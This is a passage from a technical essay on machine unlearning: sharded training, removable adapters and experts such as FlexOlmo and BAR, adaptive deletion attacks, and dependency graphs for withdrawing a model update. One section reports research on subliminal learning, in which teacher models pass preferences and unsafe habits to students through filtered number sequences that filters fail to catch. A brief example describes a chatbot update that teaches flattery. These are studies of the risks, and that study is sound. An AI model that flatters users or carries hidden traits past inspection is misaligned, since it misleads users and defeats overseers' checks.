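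A request to delete a record from slice 1 disables the whole chain. S3T therefore trains several chains before release, each with the slices in a different order. With three slices, the orders might be 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. If a record in slice 1 must be deleted, the second chain still has two working adapters, and if a record in slice 3 must be deleted too, it still has one. Four slices have 24 possible orders, but in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four orders worked almost as well as all 24. When there are no more orders than slices, a matching algorithm picks them so that no slice appears twice in the same position.

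Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure success by the expected number of deletion requests before the operator has to retrain from scratch. If requests fall on N slices at random, hitting k particular ones takes on average

N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

requests. With 5 shards of 32 slices, N is 160. A SISA operator who never retrains, and only falls back on earlier checkpoints, has nothing left once requests have hit the first slice of all five shards, after about 365 requests. S3T with at least 32 well-chosen orders lasts until they have hit all 160 slices, after about 905. In the experiments, eight orders allowed 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. When the researchers varied the number of shards and slices, the advantage reached 2.3-fold and 3-fold respectively.

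But the model gets worse long before that point. After five requests within one shard, a single chain of 32 slices has a 3% chance of keeping at least half its adapters, and using eight chains raises this to at most 25%.

Training in a chain seems to do little harm by itself. Llama 2 13B, an open language model, scored 51.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after training this way, compared with 51.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller Llama 2 7B lost more on a test of truthfulness, scoring 43.0 instead of 46.3. None of these tests involved deletions.

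S3T's removal is exact in a narrower sense than SISA's. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues require that no component trained on the deleted record remains in use, and switching off adapters achieves this. But after a deletion in slice 3, the model matches one trained only on slices 1 and 2, so it also loses what it learned from the rest of slice 3 and all of slice 4. To match a model trained on all the remaining data, the operator must eventually retrain the missing adapters.

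If the twenty updates were chained in order of arrival, removing the seventh would mean switching off the seventh through the twentieth, much as a rollback does. Chains in other orders help only if the operator has all the data before training them, and updates arrive one at a time. The operator could train a new chain that begins with the latest update, but would have to keep doing so as more arrive.

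### Prompts and examples as modules

A module can also sit in the model's input. In *LMEraser*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) train an image model on public pictures, freeze it and sort the private pictures into clusters of similar ones. Each cluster gets its own prompt and its own classifier head, a small final layer that chooses the label. The prompt is a frame of adjustable pixels, 30 pixels wide, that the system lays over the edges of every picture. New pictures use the prompt of the nearest cluster.

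To remove a picture, the operator retrains one prompt and one head. This took about 12 seconds on CIFAR-100, which had 347 clusters, and 214 seconds on SVHN, which had 30 clusters. Training a single prompt for all the private data took at least 29 minutes on every dataset. Removing half the private data from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy only from 72.8% to 69.5%.

However, the clusters themselves depend on private data, because the system forms them from a random sample of the private pictures and then assigns the rest. If someone withdraws a sampled picture, the operator has to form the clusters again. That takes only a few seconds for 1,000 pictures, but any cluster whose membership changes also needs a new prompt and head, so withdrawing one sampled picture could affect many modules.

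*Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) avoids training altogether. A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples placed before the question. Its weights do not change, so there is nothing in them to remove. To unlearn an example exactly, the operator has to choose the examples again as if the withdrawn one had never been in the collection, rather than just delete it from the input.

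If examples are selected at random, removing one that was in use means drawing a replacement. Better selection methods group the whole collection into clusters and take the example nearest each centre. An example that never appears in the input can still affect the selection by moving a centre. Muresanu and colleagues therefore use a clustering method from Ginart and colleagues that rounds the centres, so removing one example usually changes nothing. The expected computation per removal does not grow with the size of the collection or the model.

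Adding examples to the input makes every answer take more computation. With two examples on a sports task, this method needed less total computation than fine-tuning as long as the service handled fewer than about 5,200 questions per removal request. A service that answers a million questions a day would need around 190 removal requests a day to reach that point. The method therefore suits a small system with frequent removals much better than a popular chatbot.

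### Experts around a frozen public model

Adapters and prompts are small, but an update may contain billions of words. For updates of that size, *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts. Language models usually alternate attention layers, which let each token draw on the others, with feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks, called experts, side by side, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

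The router is a matrix with one row per expert. The model multiplies each row by the token's internal representation to get that expert's score, runs the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Ordinary training adjusts all the rows and experts together on all the data, so no dataset has an expert of its own.

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, which released FlexOlmo, objects that ordinary training makes including data a one-time, irreversible decision. FlexOlmo keeps the datasets apart as follows:

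1. The developers train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text and freeze it.
2. Each data owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers. The owner trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. The owner also trains a router row for the new expert. It starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the public expert's row stays fixed.
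4. The developers put the experts side by side and stack their rows to form the full router.

The experts are trained separately, but each learns to work with the same public model. A version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 46.7 for the full method before further tuning. Each expert's row in the router also gets a negative bias. During training, each expert competes for tokens only with the public one, so without the bias the router might choose it too often over the other experts.

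SISA did not settle how to send questions about a new tax law to the one update that covers it. FlexOlmo's separate router rows solve this problem. The update's expert would have its own row, learned from its own data. To remove the update, the operator deletes the expert and its row. The other experts' scores do not change, and the router uses the expert with the next-highest score wherever it would have chosen the deleted one.

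The full model has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. Four of the eight experts handle each token, so 20 billion of the model's 37 billion weights are active at a time. Router tuning is an optional final step. Shi and colleagues tested the model on 31 tasks and compared it with Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), which trains separate models and averages their output probabilities.

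| Model | Average | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| BTM, using the best two models | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

FlexOlmo's headline gain over the public model is 41%, but the averages in the table imply 24%. Much of the gain comes from maths and code, where the public model had almost no ability. The 10% advantage over BTM, the best of the merging methods tested, matches the table. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore lowers quality somewhat when computation is plentiful.

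Shi and colleagues tested opting out by removing the news expert. News writing got worse, and the other tasks hardly changed. This was a fairly easy case, since the public model already wrote news almost as well as the full system. Removing the maths expert would presumably return maths performance to a much lower level, as withdrawing the maths data should.

Running several experts also takes more computation. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a stronger public model. With all three experts active, the combined model needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. It averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the ordinary model after equal training.

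Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrank six of FlexOlmo's experts by storing only a low-rank approximation of how each one's weights differed from the public expert's, like a LoRA adapter made after training. The total fell from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion, and the average score over 120 tasks rose from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the ranks using scores on the same benchmarks, which may explain some of that rise. Reasoning tasks needed higher ranks than factual ones.

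FlexMoRE's developers belong to a Danish project to let hospitals, public bodies and companies contribute to a language model without sharing their data. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the aim is to let people download only the experts they need. Each compressed expert depends only on its original and the public model, so it can be removed as before.

Another successor, EMO, removes the fixed link between datasets and experts. Ai2 explains that choosing the domains in advance also fixes the model's modular structure, so in EMO the experts' specialities emerge during training. This may produce better groupings, but an operator could no longer withdraw a dataset by dropping one expert, because the dataset's influence could be in any of them.

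### Undoing a single edit

Some updates correct only one fact. SoLA, the system presented in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), gives each such edit its own LoRA adapter. It also stores the model's internal representation of the question's last token as a key for the edit. When a new question arrives, SoLA finds the nearest stored key and switches on that edit's adapter if the distance is below 0.01. Otherwise, the base model answers alone.

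Once an edit is made, its adapter and key stay fixed. An earlier system, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO picked the wrong adapter. Fixed keys avoid this problem. They also keep edits from affecting one another, so removing an edit leaves no trace of it in the others.

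The operator undoes an edit by deleting its key. Luo and colleagues call this the first reversible editing of its kind, but they demonstrate it on only five questions. The base model answered all five wrongly, for example dating a 1905 earthquake to 20 February instead of 9 July. Editing corrected all five answers. When the researchers then deleted four of the keys, the four corresponding answers went back to the original errors, and the fifth stayed correct.

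Four deletions provide very little evidence about how often the method fails. Even if half of all deletions failed, four in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. The design is better evidence that deletion works, since the frozen base must answer as it did before when no adapter is active. The most likely failure is that a question lies close to another edit's key and switches on the wrong adapter. Measuring how often that happens would need a test with thousands of similar edits.

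Deleting the key is enough if the edit was merely wrong, but it leaves the adapter in storage. The operator has to delete the adapter too if someone has withdrawn consent for the data used to train it.

### Updates that change behaviour

FlexOlmo's experts mainly add knowledge, and they cover clearly different subjects. Chatbot updates often change how the model behaves on every subject, so there may be no particular set of questions to send to the new module. After twenty rounds of training on user feedback, a router would have little basis for choosing among the resulting modules.

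Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found another obstacle when they extended FlexOlmo's approach to this later stage of training. Their system, BAR, has experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. When they froze all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, the tool expert scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above its starting score of 19.6, because it had to learn new special tokens and the layers that represent tokens could not change. Unfreezing those layers raised the score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning for maths also made no progress until the attention layers could change.

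BAR therefore lets each expert change its own copy of the shared layers, then averages the copies when it combines the experts. It also trains the router on a sample of data from every domain. The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven test categories. A single model retrained on all the new data averaged 47.8, or 50.5 when the developers also repeated an earlier stage of training.

Ai2 describes BAR's experts as replaceable "without touching the others", and the experiments support this for quality. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points, and no other category changed by more than two points. However, Morrison and colleagues do not discuss withdrawing data, and dropping an expert would not remove all of its influence, because its contribution to the averaged layers and its effect on the router would remain.

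The operator could repair this fairly easily. Each expert changed its copy of the shared layers independently, so one copy can be removed from the average, much as Cao and Yang forgot a number by adjusting a total. If the operator has kept every copy, averaging the remaining ones gives exactly the layers BAR would have produced without the withdrawn expert. The operator then has to retrain only the router, which used 5% of the fine-tuning data.

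BAR is a closer precedent than FlexOlmo for a chatbot's behavioural updates, but removing an update cleanly with BAR depends on records that FlexOlmo does not require. BAR's tests also combined only four experts with distinct purposes, so they do not show that averaging would work for twenty updates that all adjust the same behaviour.

### What detaching a module leaves behind

Deleting a module removes only what that module alone learned. BAR's experts, for example, all trained partly on the same general instruction-following examples. When the maths expert trained without these examples, its conversation score was 15.7 instead of 40.9. If an operator had to withdraw one of the shared examples, deleting a single expert would not be enough, because every expert trained on it.

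The frozen base raises the same problem on a larger scale. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody will ask to remove its training data, as Bourtoule and colleagues do with transfer learning. Xu and colleagues assume that public data raises no such concerns. These assumptions are just as doubtful here for text from the web.

Even deliberately separated datasets may overlap. FlexOlmo's news collection and its public text came from the same web crawl, and a classifier separated them. Any news article the classifier missed went into the public model's training data, so dropping the news expert would not remove its influence. An article pasted into a Reddit thread could likewise still influence the Reddit expert.

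Shi and colleagues measured how much text an attacker could extract. They gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths collection and checked whether any of ten attempts reproduced the continuation almost exactly. The maths expert's model succeeded for 1.6% of the documents, the full FlexOlmo for 0.7% and the public model for 0.1%. The public model had not trained on the collection, and its successes seem to come from predictable text. Most of the extraction therefore depended on the maths expert, so removing it should bring FlexOlmo's rate close to 0.1%.

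The base must also stay frozen while the modules are in use. Morrison and colleagues name this as a limitation, because upgrading the base currently means retraining every expert. An operator could instead merge old modules into a new base, but could not detach them afterward.

Optional router tuning leaves a subtler trace of an owner's data. Before tuning, each row of FlexOlmo's router depends only on one owner's data and the public model. Each owner then trains a classifier to tell private documents from public ones and uses it to pick the public documents most like the private set. The developers tune all the rows together on these samples and other public text. If the news owner later withdraws, the developers can remove the news expert and its row, but the other rows keep the adjustments from being tuned in competition with that expert, partly on samples that the news collection helped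 to choose.

Shi and colleagues state that removing a module "guarantees complete removal of its associated data", but do not say whether this still holds after router tuning. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) address part of this question in *MetaMoE*, which selects public samples in a similar way. They write that the list of chosen samples is determined by public data and carries "no private information".

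That seems wrong as a general claim, because the classifier that ranks the samples was trained on the private data. If a hospital's records concern a rare disease, its classifier will rank public pages about that disease higher than another hospital's classifier would. The list therefore reveals something about the private set, even though every page on it is public.

The trace in FlexOlmo is probably very small. The whole router has about a million of the model's 37 billion weights, and the remaining rows would give anyone little information for recovering a particular news article. The tuned model still does not meet the definition of exact unlearning, because the other rows would have ended with different values without the news data.

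An operator can avoid the problem by skipping the tuning, which lowers the average score by 1.1 points, from 52.4 to 51.3. The operator can also save the untuned rows and repeat the tuning after each removal, using only the remaining owners' samples. The original tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth as many as were used to train one expert.

Withdrawing an expert from MetaMoE would take more work. Its last stage adjusts both the experts and the router on everyone's public samples. The complete method averaged 96.2% on three image tasks, compared with 93.5% for FlexOlmo, but the last stage also changes every expert in response to the others. To withdraw one cleanly, the operator would need copies of all the experts saved before that stage, and would have to repeat the joint training without the withdrawn expert.

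## Where an update's influence spreads and which records would trace it

SISA and removable modules both require that the parts that stay have never used the withdrawn data. FlexOlmo's optional router tuning was a small exception. Larger exceptions arise when people react to a model, engineers base choices on it, its answers become training data, or copies of its data turn up elsewhere. An operator who keeps no record of these links cannot know which parts remain unaffected by the withdrawn data.

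### Requests that depend on the published model

SISA's guarantee does not cover adaptive deletion requests, which people make because of what the published model revealed. For example, people may ask for deletion after security researchers publish an attack that identifies them in the training data. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues showed with a small example how such requests break the guarantee.

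The dataset contains two copies of every labelled example, and the operator divides it at random among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for any example in its own shard and a blank for everything else. The system gives the majority answer.

- Two-thirds of the time, the two copies are in different shards. Two models then know the label and outvote the third.
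- Otherwise both copies are in the same shard, and the two models that return a blank outvote the one that knows the label.

The system's answers therefore show which pairs are split between shards. Suppose people delete every example that the system answered correctly. SISA removes these examples properly, but each remaining pair shares a shard, so the system gets every remaining example wrong. Training from scratch on the remaining examples would divide them among shards at random again and get about two-thirds right. With 100 distinct examples, about 33 would remain, and the chance that fresh training would get them all wrong is 1 in 3³³, or about 1 in 5.6 quadrillion. SISA's removal guarantees an outcome that fresh training almost never produces, so no useful bound on the difference between them can hold.

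The deleted examples contributed nothing to the remaining models' weights. The problem is that SISA keeps the old assignment of examples to shards. That assignment was random at first, but the deletions left only the pairs that had been assigned to the same shard.

Lookup tables are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on three sets of small images, CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Here the attacker could query each constituent model. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the correct label. The attacker then deleted all the images that seemed to be in the first half of the shards. If SISA matched fresh training, the models from that half would be less accurate than the others in 50% of trials.

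| Dataset, with six shards | Correct guesses of the shard | Trials in which the targeted half was less accurate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 89–95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 82–90% |
| MNIST | 20% | 85–92% |
| Expected by chance | 17% | 50% |

On MNIST the guesses were barely better than chance, but a slight bias over thousands of images was enough to show a reliable difference from fresh training. Another test, on 1,000 pictures of zeros and ones, used only the system's final answers. Its models copied the label of the nearest stored picture. Deleting 200 or more correctly classified pictures again produced a reliable difference from fresh training.

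### Hiding the random choices

Differential privacy normally hides each person's data, but the repair that Gupta and colleagues propose uses it to hide the random choices made in training, including the assignment to shards. If the published answers reveal almost nothing about those choices, then deletion requests that depend on the answers hardly depend on the choices, and the original guarantee nearly holds.

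The operator makes two changes to SISA. Each of the k shards now draws its examples independently, taking each one with probability 1/k, so an example may land in several shards or in none. (With ten shards, about 35% of the examples land in none.) The system also adds noise to the vote. Every answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and once the budget is spent, the operator retrains everything with new random choices. With a total budget of ε and a loss of ε′ per answer, the number of answers between full retrainings is

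ε² / (8ε′² ln(1/δ))

For ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, that is 22 answers. This setting also adds so much noise that a standard noisy vote among 20 models that all agreed on a yes-or-no question would return their shared answer only about 52% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants in their theorems will not give useful guarantees "in most realistic settings", but they offer experiments as evidence that less noise may be enough. Adding noise to the training of the six CIFAR-10 models reduced the attack's success to 49–60%, an interval that includes chance, but also lowered the system's accuracy before any deletions from 57% to 48%. A different attack might still work despite the noise.

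Gupta and colleagues point out that deterministic methods avoid this problem, as do methods that draw their randomness after the request, because a requester cannot react to a random choice that has not been made yet. A replay is harder to classify because it reuses the original seeds. It matches the original recipe, but once requests have depended on those seeds, it may not match a fresh run with new ones.

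The attack on random shards would not work if each update were its own shard, since the assignment would follow the order of arrival. But the choice to withdraw a faulty update is almost always adaptive, because the operator is reacting to how the model behaved. If the operator withdraws updates that turned out badly only because of an unlucky seed, the remaining updates will have luckier seeds, on average, than those in a fresh run. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a good model, but it undermines a claim that the result has the same distribution as fresh training. A log of each withdrawal request and the model versions published before it would show where that claim needs rechecking.

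### What retraining from scratch can reveal

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) argues that even full retraining may fail to protect a deleted record. In its example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a dataset. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and an observer wants to know whether the middle number is −1 or 1.

Suppose the data owners withdraw all the negative numbers if the published sum is negative, and all the positive numbers otherwise. The first dataset sums to −1, so only 2 remains. The second sums to 1, so only −2 remains. In both cases the middle number is gone, and the operator computes the new sum from scratch. But an observer who knows the owners' rule and sees only the new sum can still tell what the middle number was.

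The information remains in the pattern of which records were deleted. In a realistic case, an attack might show that one member of a small group was in the training data, after which many others in the group ask for deletion. The group's absence from the next model then reveals something about the person whose record prompted the requests.

Chourasia and Shah conclude that deleted records are safe only if the model also protects the records that remain. They prove that if a method has a deletion guarantee for non-adaptive requests and is differentially private for the remaining data, it also has a guarantee for adaptive requests, which people make after seeing earlier published models. The guarantee weakens by a fixed amount for each such model, so a long series of updates would need very strong privacy at every step.

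Real deletion requests are likely to depend on one another. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a guild of romance authors that votes on whether all its members should withdraw their books. They also describe someone who checks a model's answers, finds nothing private and leaves their data in. Other people's deletions then cause the model to start repeating that data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise warns that deleting one person's data can compromise the privacy of people who never asked for deletion.

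This objection is convincing when data is removed for privacy, especially with small groups and sensitive records. It is much weaker when an operator withdraws a faulty update. The pattern of what was withdrawn may reveal that the update existed, but the operator has probably already announced that.

### Users as a source of later training data

Users also affect later updates directly when their reactions to the model become training data, as in Cursor's loop. Removing the seventh update's own data then does not remove its influence from the data for updates eight to twenty.

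The one-weight model shows how much of an update's influence can survive. Suppose users always want a little more of what they get, so an update trained on their reactions has a target 4 above the current weight. As before, each update moves the weight halfway to its target.

- Update A starts from a weight of 0, has a target of 4 and moves the weight to 2.
- Users react to the new model, so update B has a target of 6 and moves the weight to 4.

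Without A, users would have reacted to a weight of 0. B's target would have been 4, and the weight would have ended at 2. If the operator removes A and replays B with its recorded data, the weight moves halfway from 0 to 6 and ends at 3. Half of A's effect remains, even though the replay was perfect.

3 is the right answer by the usual definition of exact unlearning, which treats the remaining data as given. Someone who withdrew consent for records in update A would probably have no claim on what other people later wrote to a chatbot, so the operator could reasonably stop there. A behavioural fault is different. If the seventh update made a chatbot flatter people and they rated the flattery highly, the next version would learn from those ratings to flatter them too.

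Reinforcement learning ties each update even more closely to earlier ones, because the model's own answers are part of the training data. To replay update eight without update seven, the operator would have to start from version six, generate new answers and score them. A program or a reward model could score them, but if the original scores came from users, the operator couldn't recover how those users would have reacted to answers they never saw.

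An operator can trace this link by storing the model version with every answer and reaction. In a loop like Cursor's, though, all the data collected since the seventh update would be tagged with versions that contained it. Discarding that data would leave updates eight to twenty with nothing to train on, which amounts to a rollback.

If the operator plans ahead and keeps a random 5% of users on a version without the newest update, those users' reactions are free of its direct influence. The operator can then compare the two groups to estimate how much the update changed the data, and has at least some clean data to retrain on. This is fairly easy if the update is a removable module, which the operator can switch off for some users, but with ordinary sequential updates it requires maintaining a second model.

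### Choices made with the removed data

Engineers pick a learning rate by comparing trial runs, build filters to select good documents, and test each update before deciding whether to keep it. If the model used in any of these steps included the seventh update, the resulting choice may carry that update's influence into later updates that weren't trained on its data.

Some decisions convey much more information than others. Choosing one of 16 learning rates conveys at most 4 bits, and choosing whether to keep an update conveys at most 1. Nobody could reconstruct a person's record from so few bits, although a different learning rate would change every weight in the later updates. A trained filter can reveal far more because it decides separately on each of perhaps millions of documents.

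*IDSISA* trains a preliminary model on the whole dataset and uses it to group similar examples before assigning them to shards. Later deletions do not change the groups. When the researchers deleted the 5,000 cat pictures in CIFAR-10 and repeated the grouping, 6.2% of the remaining pictures moved to a different shard. The paper acknowledges that the original grouping keeps a statistical imprint of the deleted data, but notes that so does any architecture or setting chosen on a full dataset, and that SISA shares this convention.

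That is only a partial defence. Bourtoule and colleagues assign examples to shards at random, so the assignment has no such imprint, even if their settings do. Ginart and colleagues' definition counts the operator's records as part of the model, so it would require recomputing IDSISA's stored groups.

To trace a choice, the operator needs a record of the options, the data and models used to compare them, and the result. The operator can then repeat the comparison without the seventh update. If the same learning rate still performs best, the operator can keep the later updates, because they would have used that rate anyway. Removing a little data rarely changes a coarse choice, as with Ginart and colleagues' rounded cluster centres. A simpler precaution is to make such choices using public data that nobody is likely to withdraw.

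### Models that teach one another

IDSISA also transfers information between shards to recover some of the accuracy that SISA loses. It uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities. When a deletion affects some shards, the operator retrains each of them partly on the correct labels and partly on the average predictions of the unaffected shards. After the removal of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, IDSISA's accuracy on the remaining classes was 84.7%, compared with 83.2% for SISA and 83.8% for grouping similar examples without distillation.

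The first deletion is safe because the teachers were not trained on the deleted data, but later deletions can be a problem. Suppose shard 2's model learns from shard 5's model, and someone then deletes a record in shard 5. Retraining shard 5's model is no longer enough, because shard 2's model has learned from a model trained on that record. Other models may also have learned from shard 2's.

IDSISA handles this with a dependency graph. Whenever one shard teaches another, the system draws an arrow from teacher to pupil. When a deletion arrives, it proceeds as follows:

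1. It lists the shards that contain the deleted data.
2. It adds every shard that can be reached from them by following arrows. The complete list is called the closure.
3. It restores each listed shard to a checkpoint from before the contamination and retrains it without the deleted data, using only unlisted shards as teachers.
4. It deletes the old arrows to and from the listed shards and draws new ones for the teachers it has just used.

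Because the teachers all come from outside the closure, the shards in it can be retrained in any order. If the closure includes every shard, no clean teachers remain, and the system retrains without distillation.

The researchers tested this with ten shards and eight deletions in a row, chosen to put the method under stress.

| Deletion | Shards containing the data | Shards retrained |
|---|---|---|
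| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |

Without distillation, the eight deletions would have required 48 retrainings. With it, they required 61, or 27% more, and two of them spread to all ten shards. The second deletion shows how this happens. After the first, four untouched shards had taught the six retrained ones. The counts imply that the second deletion hit one of those four teachers, so all six pupils had to be retrained along with it. (The paper's own tally of arrows is lower than its procedure implies, although the closure sizes fit.)

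In a less demanding test of ten deletions, no extra shards needed retraining. Every second deletion was spread so widely that it affected nearly all the shards anyway, which cleared the graph before long chains could form.

The stress test also had a dependency that the graph did not show. To save time, the researchers started every shard's model from the preliminary model, which had trained on the whole dataset. The counts are still valid, but none of those models was free of the deleted data. A closure omits any dependency that has no arrow in the graph, so it would miss this one.

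When shards teach one another, the operator needs a list of the teachers used in each retraining and a full checkpoint from just before that retraining. This adds little storage, because the system can discard a checkpoint once the corresponding arrows are gone.

### Answers used as training data

IDSISA's guarantee covers the models' weights but not predictions the system has already given out. Those predictions may end up in another model's training data.

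Companies often distil a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) that takes less computation to run. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) examines what happens when both are SISA ensembles. If every student model learns from the combined answers of all the teacher models, each student depends on all the teachers' data. Deleting one record from a teacher's data then means retraining every student, so sharding the students saves no retraining.

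The PURGE system gives each student its own group of teachers. With 20 teachers and five students, each student has four teachers. The student learns from the first teacher alone, then from the first two together, and so on, with a checkpoint at each stage. A deletion in one teacher's data affects only one student, and only from the stage at which that teacher joined. If the stages are equal in size, the affected portion averages 75% of that student's training, or 15% of the training for all five. The operator has to arrange the groups before distillation begins.

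It might seem safer to use the model's answers as data only after removing anything objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can fail in a surprising way, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
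2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Students trained this way sometimes name the teacher's favorite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, as is usually the case when a company trains a new version on answers from the previous one.

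Nief and colleagues dispute how general the effect is. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training on 10,000 sequences from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies with a rank of 32, but only 10.3% with a rank of 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also largely disappeared when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

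This is reassuring about full fine-tuning, but less so about removable modules, which are often LoRA adapters. A student that shows no preference for wolves also isn't necessarily independent of the teacher, because it still learned to reproduce the teacher's numbers and would have different weights if another teacher had generated them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait could miss.

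Stricter filtering helps only partly. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) tested a ban on some of the values that carry a trait. After 80 training steps, transfer with the ban was about a quarter of what it was without it, but the student still depended on the teacher. A filter can also add information. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of the output of teachers with an unsafe habit, but almost nothing from the control teachers. The mix of tasks that survived therefore depended on the habit. In larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the habit was still passed on. Hidden traits can also become easier to recover as the dataset grows, even without explicit mentions of them, according to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026).

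Inspecting the text is therefore a poor way to tell whether an update influenced it. The operator needs to record which model version wrote each answer and which filter selected it. Abdullah X's replay log would not be enough, since it identifies the examples used at each step but not where they came from. Outside the company, the influence usually can't be traced, because people post a chatbot's answers online without naming the version, and other developers train on them.

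### Copies in other shards

Isolation fails most simply when the same document is in two shards, because removing it from one leaves it in the other. If two copies are each assigned at random to one of 20 shards, they land in different shards 95% of the time.

Testing the finished system may not reveal that a copy of a deleted training example remains. In Gupta and colleagues' lookup example, two of the three models are trained on shards that each contain a copy, so they outvote the third. After the operator deletes one copy, only one model still returns the label. The other two return blanks and outvote it, so the system appears to have forgotten the training example even though one model still contains it in full.

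An operator can find exact copies by computing a fingerprint of each document, a short number that depends on the whole text, and looking for matches. To find near-copies, the operator has to compare short word sequences, because changing a headline alters the fingerprint but leaves most sequences intact. Paraphrases and translations share few sequences with the original, so the operator would have to compare meanings, using a model that will make some mistakes.

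It is best to do this before training, so the operator can keep one copy of each document or at least put all the copies in the same shard. IDSISA's grouping of similar examples should help keep copies together, although the paper did not test it on duplicates.

How far the search should go depends again on the reason for removal. Someone who withdraws a medical record presumably wants every copy gone. If a newspaper withdraws an article, the operator has no obvious duty to remove another paper's account of the same event, because that account belongs to someone else. A factual error is the hardest case, because the model will learn the same mistake from any paraphrase of it.

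### A dependency graph for the twenty updates

IDSISA's graph covers shards that influence one another's training, but an operator can extend the same idea to every kind of link. Each dataset, model version, filter and set of generated answers gets an entry, with an arrow to anything made with it.

If the operator trained the twenty updates in sequence, the graph adds little, because all thirteen later updates are in the closure.

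Suppose instead that each update is a separate module on a frozen base, and that the operator's records show the following links.

| Update | How the seventh update reached it | Record that shows the link |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Users rated answers while module 7 was active | Model version stored with each rating |
| 11 | Its data include copies of documents in update 7 | Index of duplicates |
| 12 | It trained on answers written while module 9 was active | Model version stored with each answer |
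| 15 | A filter trained on update 7's data chose its documents | Log of the filter's training data |
| 18 | It learned from module 12's output probabilities | List of teachers |

To find the closure, the operator starts with updates 7 and 11, because update 11 holds some of the same data as update 7. Updates 9 and 15 depend directly on update 7, update 12 depends on 9, and update 18 depends on 12, so the operator adds all four. Nothing else depends on any of these six updates, so the search ends. The operator detaches module 7, repairs the other five modules and leaves the remaining fourteen alone.

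To repair update 9, the operator has to retrain it without the affected ratings, and update 11 has to be retrained without the copies. The operator has to generate new answers for update 12, and can't repair update 18 until the new module 12 is ready. Update 15 may need no retraining if a filter built without update 7's data picks the same documents.

The closure stays small only if the updates are sparsely connected. Suppose each new update draws on just one earlier update, chosen at random. When the seventh arrives, it makes up one-seventh of the collection. On average, it and everything derived from it keep that share as the collection grows, so after twenty updates they number 20/7, or about 2.9, and removing the seventh means redoing about two others. But if every update learns from users of a live model with all the modules switched on, removing the seventh means redoing all thirteen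 later ones, as in a chain. Separate modules therefore help little if all their data comes through the same chatbot.

The graph shows where influence could have spread but not how much, so an arrow may represent only ten ratings out of a million. An operator could ignore such weak links, but the removal would no longer be exact, and the operator would need some other reason, such as a proven bound, to believe that the remaining influence is small.

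### Orders to delete derived models

Regulators have already asked companies to trace data to the models built with it. In draft guidance from 2020, quoted by Gupta and colleagues, the UK's data protection regulator acknowledged that erasing someone's data may require retraining or deleting a model.

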